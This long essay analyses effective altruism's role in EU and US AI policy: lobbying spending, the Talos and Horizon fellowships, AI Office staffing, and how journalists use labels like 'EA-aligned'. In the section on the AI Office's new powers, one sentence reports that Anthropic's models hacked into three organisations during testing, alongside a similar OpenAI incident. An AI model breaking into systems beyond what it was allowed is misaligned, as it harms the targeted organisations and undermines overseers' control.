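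The digital industry spent €151 million on EU lobbying in 2025, up from €113 million in 2023 and €97 million in 2021, according to a study by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, reported in Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). That is more than 300 times FLI's budget, but the comparison exaggerates FLI's disadvantage because the industry's total covers every digital law. Amnesty International puts Amazon's annual lobbying budget at €7 million, about sixteen times FLI's, though Amazon also lobbies on much besides AI. Still, technology companies lobbied more on AI than on any other subject in the first half of 2025, according to MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025), a summary of the same study.

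Meetings are a better measure of lobbying on a single law. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory counted them in *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, written for Social Europe during the negotiations in 2023. Companies and their associations accounted for 66 percent of MEPs' meetings on AI that year and 86 percent of those held by senior Commission officials. Google's chief executive met three commissioners in one day. Vranken campaigns against corporate lobbying, and a count of meetings doesn't show who persuaded whom.

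FLI's side could also spend more than FLI's Brussels budget suggests. The Bundestag's lobby register (2026) shows that FLI received about €38.5 million in donations in 2025, nearly all of it an unrestricted gift from the Lightcone Foundation. FLI also funds other organisations. In 2023 it gave €365,000 to The Future Society, a think tank that works on the AI Act. That was almost a fifth of the think tank's budget of just under €2 million (LobbyFacts, *The Future Society*). Even if The Future Society had spent its whole budget on lobbying, the two groups together would have spent about 2 percent of the industry's total for that year.

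Brussels watchdogs directed their accusations of hidden influence mainly at the companies. Seven months before Politico wrote about Horizon's fellows, *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (2023) described "covert groups" and "tech-funded experts" who had weakened the AI Act on the companies' behalf. The accusations continued after the Act passed. In *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*, Meyer (2025) reported that lawmakers who had helped shape the Act feared the EU would weaken it under pressure from American companies and the Trump administration. None of the five terms appears in the headline or opening of either piece.

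### A fellowship that advertised itself

Field-building in Brussels began in public. In *Announcing the EU Tech Policy Fellowship* (2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Training for Good offered to "catapult" graduates into careers in European technology policy. It said the programme was for "EAs with the ambition to play an important role" in shaping that policy, and thanked the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker within effective altruism, for funding it. The post is almost entirely about field-building, though it doesn't use the term.

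Fellows read about AI governance for six weeks, about four hours a week plus a discussion, and then spent a week in Brussels at workshops and networking events. Some went on to placements of about three months at hosts such as The Future Society and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a long-established think tank. The others got a month's stipend and help with applications to the European Commission or political parties. The stipends were modest, mostly between €1,250 and €1,750 a month. The organisers reasoned that getting into policy work was the hard part and that people who managed it could "positively influence" policy later.

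The programme is now called the Talos Fellowship, and its organisers still publish their ambitions. In *Talos Network needs your support in 2025*, Conrad set targets for 2030 of more than 400 graduates, with 200 of them in AI policy careers and at least ten in "highly significant roles". The appeal raised nothing on Manifund, a site where anyone can fund a project. By November 2025, the Talos Network counted 58 of its 83 alumni in jobs that contributed directly to AI policy and safety, including some at the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models.

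In the same post, Talos wrote that most of its money had come from Coefficient Giving and that this had become a handicap. Government institutions can be wary of who pays for outside fellows, and some have rules against taking staff whose whole salary comes from one American donor. So Talos asked for €200,000 from other sources to pay for government placements. More varied funding would make the programme less dependent on one donor and placements easier to get, but it would not change what the fellows had learned or whom they knew. Critics disliked something similar about Horizon in Washington. However, Talos explained all this on an open forum, and one of its hosts, the Centre for Future Generations (2025), states on its website that Talos pays for the placements.

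Talos described regular talks and social events for more than 100 professionals under a heading that a critic could quote, "Coordinating a high-touch network". Those events may help people plan together later, but Talos does not describe any joint plan. Its list of hosts is also broader than the heading suggests, and includes the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Open Markets Institute, which are better known for work on rights and corporate power than on extinction risk.

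*Current paths to impact in EU AI policy* (2024), a post by an anonymous forum member, is easier to hold against the movement. It calls the AI Office "overall the largest opportunity for impact" and urges readers to apply and to send their talented friends. The writer uses "Theory of Change" twice, mainly for the fairly ordinary regulatory aim of making sure that the largest risks and the largest companies get the most supervision. The writer does not use "inside game", but recommends a career in an important national administration as a way "to keep the pressure on from the inside". The writer stayed anonymous because discussing such paths openly might hurt their reputation. That is an odd reason if the advice was as innocent as most of it looks, although officials of any persuasion might prefer not to publish their career tactics.

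### Who works in the AI Office?

Two years later, a reporter asked whether people had followed this kind of advice. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, wrote that many officials in the AI Office's safety unit "have effective altruism links" and that the movement's focus on catastrophe had growing influence there. He set that focus against a tradition of AI ethics based on human rights, and warned that the outcome could affect how the EU regulates AI companies. MLex, a news service for lawyers and lobbyists, published the article on 25 March 2026 and labelled it comment.

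Only the opening of the MLex commentary is free to read, and it uses none of the five terms. "Effective altruism links" is Bertuzzi's own wording, and the opening doesn't specify whether he means beliefs, past grants or former employers. It also doesn't name the officials or give their number. The full commentary may include these details, but non-subscribers who cite it are relying on two or three sentences.

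Neither the Commission nor any effective altruist organisation seems to have published a reply. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*, published soon afterwards, summarised five other analyses but not Bertuzzi's. The nearest thing to an official answer came that spring, when Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, replied to a Polish MEP who had asked whether the office had enough experts. She said the safety unit had more than 40 staff, most of them with technical backgrounds, especially in cybersecurity, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*. These figures do not contradict Bertuzzi, because a cybersecurity expert can also be an effective altruist.

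His claim is plausible on other grounds. Talos says it has alumni in the office, though it does not say how many. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in September 2025 that the safety unit's first member of staff, Jan Brauner, had come from Oxford University and RAND, and that others had come from Google and Britain's AI Security Institute. It did not report the recruits' beliefs. Transformer disclosed that FLI funds its publisher, the Tarbell Center. Tarbell also has ties to this network because it began as part of Training for Good, which launched the fellowship.

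Pay and hiring rules may explain much of the pattern. Transformer reported salaries at the office of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn millions. Applicants must be EU citizens and wait months for an answer. People who accept those terms when a company would pay them many times more are likely to be unusually worried about AI, and many will have encountered effective altruism. The Commission could end up with a unit of such people without anyone deliberately filling it with them. The forum post shows that at least one person did encourage this, but not how many readers acted on the advice.

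The evidence for Bertuzzi's larger claim, about influence, is mixed. Two analysts at the European Policy Centre complained that the code of practice for general-purpose AI does not treat gender-based discrimination and violence as a systemic risk, the category that brings the heaviest duties. This is roughly what one would expect if concern about catastrophe had crowded out attention to rights. But Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* blamed the code's weak protection against bias and social harm on successful lobbying by the large technology companies. Both explanations could be partly true, and choosing between them would require drafts of the code and records of who asked for each change.

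The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models itself and require companies to correct problems. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that the office still depends partly on the companies' own criteria for what counts as safe and when to stop testing. If this is right, company engineers shape enforcement at least as much as the opinions of 40 officials do.

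Events have also made it harder to separate speculative dangers from present ones. Days before the powers took effect, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's models had hacked into three organisations during testing, shortly after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. It also reported that the EU was adding 38 people to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by November the Commission was questioning both companies about safety incidents. Any regulator would have asked about such incidents, whatever its staff thought about the distant future.

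### AlgorithmWatch's case against the priorities

The fullest European criticism is about what deserves attention and money. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) sets out AlgorithmWatch's objections to effective altruism and to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions today. The paper accepts that AI carries long-term risks, but objects that talk of superintelligence treats its arrival as a given, so that the public debates how to control it and never whether to build it.

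Loi and colleagues also object to the longtermist arithmetic. If extinction would prevent trillions of future lives, then even a 1 percent chance of it outweighs any harm to people alive now, including violations of their rights. They point out that the 1 percent comes from asking experts for their opinions about something that has never happened, so it can't be checked by repeated trials, as the odds on a coin can. They also suspect that longtermists favour dangers with short, easily modelled causes, though they concede that this needs empirical research. They argue that rights violations could weaken democracy until governments can no longer cooperate against a catastrophe, and they think this route to collapse is about as plausible as AI that escapes control.

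This objection is strong against longtermist philosophy but weaker against AI safety policy, because someone who expects a catastrophe within ten years can justify worrying about it without appealing to future generations. The paper also claims that genuine dialogue between the two camps is impossible while longtermist methods dominate. But by then FLI had signed joint letters with digital-rights groups and pushed for the same duties on developers as those groups did.

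Loi and colleagues write that the two schools "receive outsized resources", and cite $336 million from Open Philanthropy for safety research. They give no comparable figure for rights-based work, but the imbalance is probably real. They attribute it to the ideas suiting Silicon Valley, since a company can fund research on extinction without threatening its profits. That may be true of research grants, but it fits poorly with what happened in Brussels, where FLI asked for binding duties that Google and Microsoft opposed. Loi and colleagues also say the ideas suit the current American administration, but by October 2026 President Trump was calling existential risk from AI a "hoax", as Uuk (2026) noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

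The paper names FLI and Open Philanthropy as influential and describes a "general encroachment of effective altruist ideas, personnel, and money", with Politico among its sources. Its detailed example is the fellow in Senator Martin Heinrich's office in Washington. AlgorithmWatch treats this placement as proof of a direct channel of influence, although the placement shows only that the fellow was there. The main text uses none of the five terms and does not accuse anyone of infiltration. As a remedy, the paper proposes different work, such as assessing AI systems for their effects on fundamental rights, testing chatbots for election misinformation and investigating the conditions of the workers who train AI.

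By September 2026, CEPS's *Europe needs a more strategic approach for tackling AI risks* (2026) had warned that the debate over AI's risks was "becoming divisive". CEPS had hosted some of the fellowship's first placements four years earlier.

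## What does "EA-aligned" tell the reader of a news report?

The label "EA-aligned" is rare in news reports. Reporters more often write "EA-linked", "EA-affiliated" or "tied to effective altruism", and they use these phrases for at least five kinds of fact: what people call themselves, what they believe about AI, who has paid for their work, where they used to work and whom they know. Bertuzzi's phrase about the AI Office, "effective altruism links", could describe an official who calls herself an effective altruist or one who used to share a flat with an effective altruist.

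In a September explainer for Axios, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, Scribner (2026) calls Open Philanthropy "an EA-linked organization" in his own voice. The phrase is accurate but vague, because it leaves out that the organisation funds much of the movement. He uses none of the five strategy terms in their exact form.

### Five kinds of tie

The label is most reliable when people apply it to themselves. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA* (2025), an Anthropic employee wrote "I identify as an EA" and added that many colleagues did too. A reader can conclude that this person accepts the movement's general approach to doing good. The person's politics on AI are much harder to guess, because much of the strongest opposition to Anthropic also comes from people associated with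 effective altruism, as the same employee pointed out. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 70 percent of the movement's members were left-leaning, but a reader can't infer much from that about an individual member's view of a licensing bill.

Belief about AI is a weaker basis for the label. In March 2024 The Daily Beast discussed Edouard Harris, who had co-written a State Department-funded report on AI risk and insisted he was not an effective altruist. The outlet replied that he had spent years on LessWrong, which it called an "EA forum", and had once collaborated with MIRI, though it admitted the nature of the work was unclear. It concluded that he "at least shares many of the movement's views". He may, but if fear of AI were enough to earn the label, it would apply to most Americans. Nolan and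 Forlini also cite a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

Grants are easier to check. In 2020 Open Philanthropy gave the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, a grant specifically for its researcher Paul Scharre. According to Politico, Scharre later argued for licensing advanced AI. A reader can conclude that the funder thought his work worth paying for, and might reasonably wonder whether he would hesitate to annoy it. But taking that position after the grant doesn't show that the money changed his mind, because funders look for people who already find their subject important. CNAS said that it takes no institutional positions and accepts money from a broad range of sources.

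Past jobs can tell a reader a good deal or almost nothing, and one article has examples of both. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an investigation for the Stanford Review, Wang (2026) looked into the two leaders of Guidelight AI Standards, a nonprofit that had supported an open letter in July 2026 in which 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to slow down automated AI development. One leader, Page Hedley, was a director at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025, has had an account on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015, and spoke at one of the movement's conferences in 2016. This is good evidence that he has been close to the movement for ten years. Wang adds that Longview received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund, but the fund collapsed in 2022, two years before Hedley took the job.

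The evidence linking the other leader, Steven Adler, to EA is much weaker. He worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, and Wang calls its founder a "fellow effective altruist" without giving a source. Adler also donated to a political committee that gets most of its money from a group funded mainly by Anthropic, but he may simply have agreed with the committee. Wang's own phrases, "EA-affiliated" and "ties to EA", apply equally to Hedley's ten years and Adler's donation.

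Personal ties raise questions about conflicts of interest more than about belief. In February 2025 Fortune reported that Anthropic had "quietly hired" Holden Karnofsky, the husband of its president, Daniela Amodei, to help with safety strategy. The company had not announced the hire, although Karnofsky had listed the job on LinkedIn. The marriage is relevant to anyone weighing his opinion of Anthropic, but it is weak evidence of what Amodei thinks, since spouses can disagree about philosophy.

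### The fellowship wording that disappeared

Interest, belief and affiliation are hardest to separate in the fellowship that became Horizon. In 2023 spokespeople for Horizon and Open Philanthropy told Politico that neither group screened applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. Politico then quoted a Google document, last updated by Open Philanthropy in August 2022, that invited applications from people who shared the funder's "interests in global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts". It also said the programme valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect candidates "to share any particular worldview or affiliation". By October 2023 Horizon's web page about the fellowship did not include this language.

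The two halves of the document are compatible, because someone can take a serious interest in catastrophic risks and still conclude that AI is unlikely to cause one. But people who think the whole subject is science fiction seldom apply to work on it, so choosing applicants by interest will favour those who believe the risks are real, even if nobody asks what they believe.

The organisers had been more open about their preferences a year earlier. In August 2021, posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as Technology Policy Fellowship, they answered a question about how their programme would differ from TechCongress and the fellowships of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. They wrote that the experience would be much the same, but that they were "particularly excited" about applicants who, like Open Philanthropy, were mainly concerned with how a few technologies, above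 all AI and biosecurity, would affect the world in the long run. Two years later, Horizon and Open Philanthropy cited those two programmes to Politico as precedents. The comparison was fair with regard to placing fellows in Congress, but the organisers had themselves said the programmes differed in how they selected fellows.

The 2021 application, described on Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship* page, also asked candidates to explain in up to 200 words how their interests and plans "align with Open Philanthropy's goals". A separate essay asked for one specific policy idea of the candidate's choice. For the 2022 round, Open Philanthropy replaced the single statement with short answers about motivation and experience. It described the programme as meant for people with "an interest in, experience with, or expertise relevant to" the long-term effects of these technologies. Under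 that wording, an expert who thought the fears overblown could qualify. The page also referred applicants to a separate FAQ, which may be the one that Politico quoted.

The denial is accurate if "screen" means turning people away for having the wrong beliefs, but misleading if it suggests that the funder had no preference, because the organisers announced one in 2021.

The disappearance of the wording is weaker evidence. Politico compared an Open Philanthropy document with a web page from Horizon, which by then ran the fellowship. Horizon may have written its page from scratch, or it may have left out a sentence that had become awkward. Politico printed no explanation from either organisation. Open Philanthropy's own page for the 2022 round remains online with a note about the name change, and still lists managing the long-term effects of technology as a top priority. Records of rejected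 applicants would be better evidence than any of these pages. Until someone publishes them, a reporter can fairly write that the funder preferred fellows interested in long-term risks, but not that a particular fellow holds the funder's views.

### Paul Christiano and the reported revolt

In March 2024, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that staff at NIST, the US standards agency, had threatened to resign. They expected Paul Christiano, who had advised Britain's taskforce, to get a senior post at NIST's new AI Safety Institute, and feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism "could compromise the institute's objectivity and integrity". The choice reportedly came directly from the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, and one source alleged that officials had rushed Christiano through the hiring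 process.

VentureBeat had at least two anonymous sources, whom it described as having "direct knowledge of the situation". It did not say whether they worked at NIST or how many people had threatened to leave. It had asked Raimondo, Christiano and the institute's director for comment, but none had replied by publication. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *NIST staffers revolt against expected appointment of 'effective altruist' AI researcher* wrote that such sourcing "could just mean that two people are disgruntled" and might themselves resign. The forum's users are generally sympathetic to Christiano, but the point is fair. A week later The Daily Beast wrote of "a mutiny brewing" at the agency, without mentioning how few sources there were.

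The sources were right about the appointment. In April, Raimondo named Christiano the institute's head of AI safety. The revolt remained unconfirmed. An Ars Technica report, reposted on Slashdot as *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*, referred to "rumors" that staff opposed the hiring and attributed the threats of resignation to VentureBeat, which had named nobody who resigned. The Slashdot headline was also wrong about Christiano's job, since Elizabeth Kelly was the institute's director.

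Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists defended the choice. He told VentureBeat that President Biden's order gave the institute work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, for which Christiano was "extremely qualified". Another commenter on the forum doubted this, and Christiano is indeed best known for AI alignment research. Kaushik also acknowledged the staff's worries, saying that testing general-purpose models for hypothetical risks was "uncharted territory" for an agency built on careful measurement, and that Raimondo should reconsider if NIST would lose its best scientists over the appointment.

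Kaushik's point would have applied to almost any candidate. Nobody had an established way of measuring these dangers, so whoever took the job would have relied heavily on judgement. It was therefore legitimate for Christiano's future colleagues to discuss his published views on AI risk. VentureBeat mostly used the label instead, calling him "known for his ties" to effective altruism without describing those ties. British reporters had described several such ties the year before. Neither VentureBeat nor The Daily Beast used any of the five terms. VentureBeat wrote of "ties", "association" and "adherents", and The Daily Beast of "EA affiliated figures", all in the reporters' own words.

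### People who refuse the label

Anthropic's leaders have tried to distance themselves from effective altruism. In March 2025 Daniela Amodei told Wired, "I'm not the expert on effective altruism", said she did not identify with the terminology and called it "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee and the former wife of William MacAskill, said that she had met effective altruists at the company but that effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization".

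*Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA* responded by listing the company's ties to effective altruism. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, which commits members to give away a tenth of their income, and Askell was the 67th. Amodei had lived with Karnofsky and Christiano when he and Christiano were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. Dustin Moskovitz, Sam Bankman-Fried and Jaan Tallinn, three of the movement's largest funders, were early investors in Anthropic. The post accepted that the Amodeis need not call themselves effective altruists, but said it was dishonest to suggest that the company had no strong ties to the movement.

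A commenter then quoted the couple's 2017 wedding page, seemingly written by Daniela Amodei, which said "We are both excited about effective altruism" and asked guests to donate to charities that GiveWell recommended. The page bears directly on what she told Wired, though others thought it was unfair to quote it. She may have stopped identifying with the movement, but it is hard to believe that the wife of GiveWell's co-founder knew as little about effective altruism as her answer implied. When Scribner wrote in 2026 that neither Amodei "has identified as an effective altruist", he was repeating a narrow claim that may be literally true.

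The Anthropic employee who identified as an effective altruist called the company "vastly more EA-flavored" than almost any other large company but much less so than the movement's own organisations. This employee found the Wired quotations misleading on their own and wished that Anthropic were less evasive, but sympathised with anyone whose old statements a journalist searches for hypocrisy. Daniela Amodei later gave a better answer herself, comparing her position to overlapping with a political ideology in some ways without having a political affiliation.

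People have good reasons to avoid the label. Bankman-Fried's fraud disgraced it, some of them have changed their minds, and by September 2026 Trump administration officials were using it as an insult. One commenter who recruits for effective altruist organisations said several candidates for leadership jobs had declined because they did not want the forum scrutinising their private lives.

But refusing the label doesn't help much. The Daily Beast discounted Harris's denial, saying that many people were "reluctant to use that label" after FTX collapsed and that there were "many ways to tell" who subscribed to the ideology. By that reasoning, a member would be expected to deny it too, so no answer Harris gave could have cleared him.

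Saying nothing about ties to the movement works no better. In *The cult that wants to give human rights to robots*, published in spiked, Orlowski (2026) wrote that the movement's influence had been "kept well hidden" until the fallout from a Wall Street Journal profile of Askell that February. But Politico had reported Karnofsky's marriage and Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic more than two years earlier, and Time had described the company's ties to the movement in 2024. In November 2026, the headline of an UnHerd column about Anthropic's new billionaires, *Effective Altruism's big payday* (Stock, 2026), still attached the movement's name to the company's fortune.

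A commenter on the forum suggested an answer that avoids most of this. Someone who has left the movement can admit they once belonged, say they have left and explain what changed. A reporter can check that answer, and it leaves critics less to uncover later.

### From Open Philanthropy to Coefficient Giving

When Open Philanthropy, the movement's main funder, became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, it gave reasons other than escaping the EA label. Outsiders still equated Open Philanthropy with Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, although it was working with more and more donors, and they often confused it with better-known organisations. Staff had met journalists who thought it was part of OpenAI. A naming agency came up with the new name. A coefficient multiplies whatever is next to it, "co" suggests collaboration, and "efficient" refers to the funder's concern with results per dollar.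 In Vox's *One of the world's most influential philanthropies is changing its name* (2025), the chief executive, Alexander Berger, said that the change was a return to the original ambition of advising many donors, not an attempt to solve a problem. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the organisation would now offer free advice to anyone looking to give away significant amounts.

These reasons are believable. The old name did not refer to effective altruism, so dropping it could not remove the association, which Vox called inescapable. A funder embarrassed by the movement is unlikely to have chosen a new name that emphasised efficiency. The main announcement does not mention effective altruism, but on the same day the organisation told readers of the movement's forum that its relationship with them would not change and that it would keep funding the groups that help their community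 grow.

Two details in the announcement matter more to anyone who tracks the funding. The word "Open" had stood partly for unusual transparency, and in its early years the organisation published notes from nearly every conversation its staff had with experts, but it now says that this "didn't scale well". Each of its funds will also show its own featured grants, instead of all grants appearing in a single central database, and will list only the donors who agree to be named. Politico's work in 2023 depended heavily on grants that the funder had published. If future reporters find less to work with, that will be due more to the new website than to the new name. The new name may still confuse readers, who may not realise that a 2023 article and a 2026 article concern the same funder. Scribner avoided this problem by giving both names.

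### What a report should state

In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt argues that when a story raises fears of out-of-control AI, reporters should disclose who is giving the warning, what ideas shaped it and who funds that person's work. When the Future of Life Institute lobbies Washington, for instance, reporters should mention that it received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2021. Readers judge a small charity and a rich one differently, and they are entitled to know which they are hearing from. Neither her essay nor its examples use any of the five terms.

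Some people inside the movement have made a similar argument against their own side. In the discussion of Anthropic's candour, one commenter guessed that the company's "EA-aligned equity" might be worth between $5 billion and $30 billion or more. The exact label appears in few other places, and here it describes shares, presumably those whose owners would give the proceeds to the movement's causes. Another commenter replied that such wealth creates a conflict of interest. Effective altruists might go easy on Anthropic, or hesitate to propose rules that would hurt it, because their present or future funders own part of it. Even if everyone involved is sincere, an outsider would be right to discount effective altruists' advice until they showed that the money had not affected it.

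Knowing who paid for a claim does not settle whether it is true, and Weiss-Blatt overlooks this in writing that "the validity of the claims hardly matters" to those who spread them. A grant also does not reveal what its recipient thinks. Even Open Philanthropy's AI staff have disagreed about which grants to recommend. RAND said that strict guidelines prevent any funder from influencing its findings. Such denials are routine, and Nancy Connell's account of pressure at Johns Hopkins is a reason not to accept them all. Her account also shows how to check them, because she described what her managers had asked for.

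Reporters could therefore disclose the money and base their account of people's views on what those people have said or written. At a minimum, a report that uses "EA-aligned" or a similar label should name the kind of tie, give its date and say whether it continues. If the tie is a grant, the report should name the funder and, if known, the amount. It should also state the person's own position on the policy and print any denial of the label alongside the evidence against that denial. The same rule should apply to people who say that AI is safe, many of whom work for or invest in companies that sell it.

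"Scharre, whose work Open Philanthropy funded in 2020, favours licensing" states the tie in about as much space as calling him EA-aligned, and a reader can check every part of it. A reporter who cannot say what the tie is should leave the label out.

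## How did the language become a political charge in 2025 and 2026?

Much of the Trump administration's September 2026 case against effective altruism goes back to articles the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt wrote in 2023. She read what small safety groups had published about persuading the public and added up what their donors had spent. Later critics borrowed her totals and her word "playbook" far more often than they quoted the groups' own vocabulary. Of the five terms, only "EA-aligned" appears regularly in their accusations.

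### Tested messages and counted money

In April 2023 Weiss-Blatt (2023) wrote on her blog that "there's a clear playbook" behind the alarm about AI. She said the press was promoting Sam Altman, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Tristan Harris, a social media critic who had turned to AI. Her post announced a Techdirt article, *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, which collects some of Altman's gloomiest remarks to interviewers. Altman was selling AI and Yudkowsky wanted it stopped, so the three had no common goal to plan for, and "playbook" here can only mean a shared habit of frightening people for attention.

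Later that year Weiss-Blatt published two long pieces on what she called "The AI Panic Campaign". The newsletter Ben's Bites summarized them in *AI panic campaigns are targeting to influence public policy*. According to the summary, the Campaign for AI Safety and the Existential Risk Observatory were surveying people to learn which wording best convinced them that AI would cause extinction, and broke the results down by age, gender and politics. "Dangerous AI" worked better with Republicans and "superintelligent AI" with Democrats. The groups also sent governments proposals, such as a ban on training systems above a set amount of computing power, and hoped to influence the British summit that autumn. Weiss-Blatt considered this manipulation. The newsletter describes the aim as pushing a fringe idea into the mainstream, which others would call shifting the Overton window, but it uses none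 of the five terms.

The groups tested their messages in public. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Nik, of the Campaign for AI Safety, wrote that he was testing messages for a handbook on how to communicate existential risk and call for a moratorium. He invited readers to send in narratives for the surveys, linked to results for billboards and mentioned a trial radio advertisement in Cairns, Australia. The campaign's account held $2,073.24, and a Slack group called AGI Moratorium HQ had more than 160 members. The Existential Risk Observatory also published its studies on the forum. Participants rated their concern about AI from 0 to 10 before and after seeing a media item.

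This was planned persuasion, and the Slack group shows that some campaigners discussed their work with one another. But charities and political parties also test messages, and a survey about which words persuade people can't show whether the campaigners believe what they say.

A more awkward example, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), appeared in November 2025. It tested messages on 1,063 people and argued that talk of extinction had not produced lasting public pressure, whereas concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. One of the researchers worked for the Centre for Future Generations, the Brussels think tank that hosts Talos fellows. A critic could fairly ask whether people who mainly fear extinction were choosing to talk about unemployment because it works better. MIRI had accused more pragmatic groups of something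 similar. Message tests can't show whether such speakers are misleading their audience or only choosing an emphasis, because that depends on whether they also worry about unemployment.

Weiss-Blatt published her count of the money in Techdirt in December 2023. She used the donors' own websites and public lists of donations to reach a total of half a billion dollars, leaving out grants for work on jobs, privacy, fairness and disinformation. By her figures, Open Philanthropy had supplied over 90 percent of the Center for AI Safety's funds, and Elon Musk nearly 90 percent of the Future of Life Institute's. She called all this a "well-oiled" machine, but she also noted that many people who signed the institute's 2023 letter for a six-month pause did not believe AI threatened human survival and had signed to draw attention to other risks. She expected the backlash to come in 2024, but the federal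 government did not take it up until 2025.

### Horizon again, and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In 2025 the Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, returned to the fellows Politico had written about two years before. Its article, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, focused on a new subject, export controls on advanced chips. Many effective altruists want to keep the best chips from China. The Examiner cited two profiles on Horizon's website. One described a fellow on the House Foreign Affairs Committee who had worked on "supporting export controls", and the other described a fellow who had researched them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency in charge of them.

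The Examiner then turned to Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow. In August 2025, Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most powerful chips. His office did not respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. Horizon answered that it takes no policy positions and that the host organisation decides what a fellow works on. A source close to the institute added that the fellows disagree about export controls and effective altruism.

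Like Politico, the Examiner could not connect a fellow to the text of a bill. It also acknowledged that national security hawks want the same controls, so Banks had little need for an effective altruist to suggest them. By its count, Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, which would be unusual for a left-wing scheme. The article reprinted Tim Stretton's 2023 complaint about the AI "industry" placing staff in Congress without giving its date, and it kept "industry", the word Politico had put in brackets. That word fits even less well here, because the bill would limit what Nvidia, the industry's main supplier of chips, could sell abroad. The Examiner supplied the label "Effective Altruism-linked" itself and used none of the five terms.

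David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, gave the accusation its best-known name that November. In *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Roytburg (2025) reported for Fortune on a post in which Sacks blamed the public's distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires. Sacks cited a poll and Weiss-Blatt's research. By then she had counted more than $1 billion in funding and mapped hundreds of groups. She traced much of the money to Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried.

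Weiss-Blatt had counted money for studying or reducing existential risk, including technical research. Sacks changed the figure's meaning by calling it "propaganda money", as if donors had spent the whole sum on public relations. Weiss-Blatt's own conclusion, that the field was "not a grassroots movement" and ran from the top down, was closer to Sacks's description than to her own data.

Open Philanthropy's spokesperson answered that AI could speed up science and economic growth but also posed "unprecedented risks", that leaders of both parties shared this view, and that the organisation supported nonpartisan work on those risks. In the statement, the spokesperson did not dispute the billion dollars or explain how much had gone on communications, though that breakdown would have been the most useful reply to Sacks. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a blog on effective altruism, made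 a better defence. He told Fortune that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers the billionaires talk about, so any attempt by the donors to spread fear of extinction had mostly failed.

Roytburg uses "EA-aligned" in her own voice to describe organisations that want heavy regulation or a pause. She contrasts them with Open Philanthropy, which she says prefers technical research. Her article does not use the other four terms. She says the groups on Weiss-Blatt's map share similar language "but not necessarily coordination".

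### Who pays the reporters?

The Washington Examiner next turned to the press in *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, an article about the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays the salaries of reporters at Bloomberg, Time, the Guardian, NBC News and other outlets. The article relied mainly on Tarbell's own list of donors and on articles by the 2025 fellows. Open Philanthropy was the largest donor. The Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder popular with effective altruists, had each given between $100,000 and $1 million. The programme had grown from seven fellows in 2024 to sixteen in 2025.

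The Examiner found that many of the fellows' stories took angles popular with safety advocates. Its examples include chatbots that might encourage eating disorders, deepfakes, cheating, biased models and data centres' energy use. Most of these are the present harms that critics in 2023 had accused the same donors of pushing aside. The Examiner explained this by saying that bad news about AI suits effective altruists whatever the subject. That may be true, but by that reasoning almost any critical reporting on AI would count as evidence of the donors' influence.

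Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's director, replied that the center was independent of its donors and that fellows and their newsrooms were independent of the center. The Examiner also reported that editors check the fellows' work the same way they check everyone else's.

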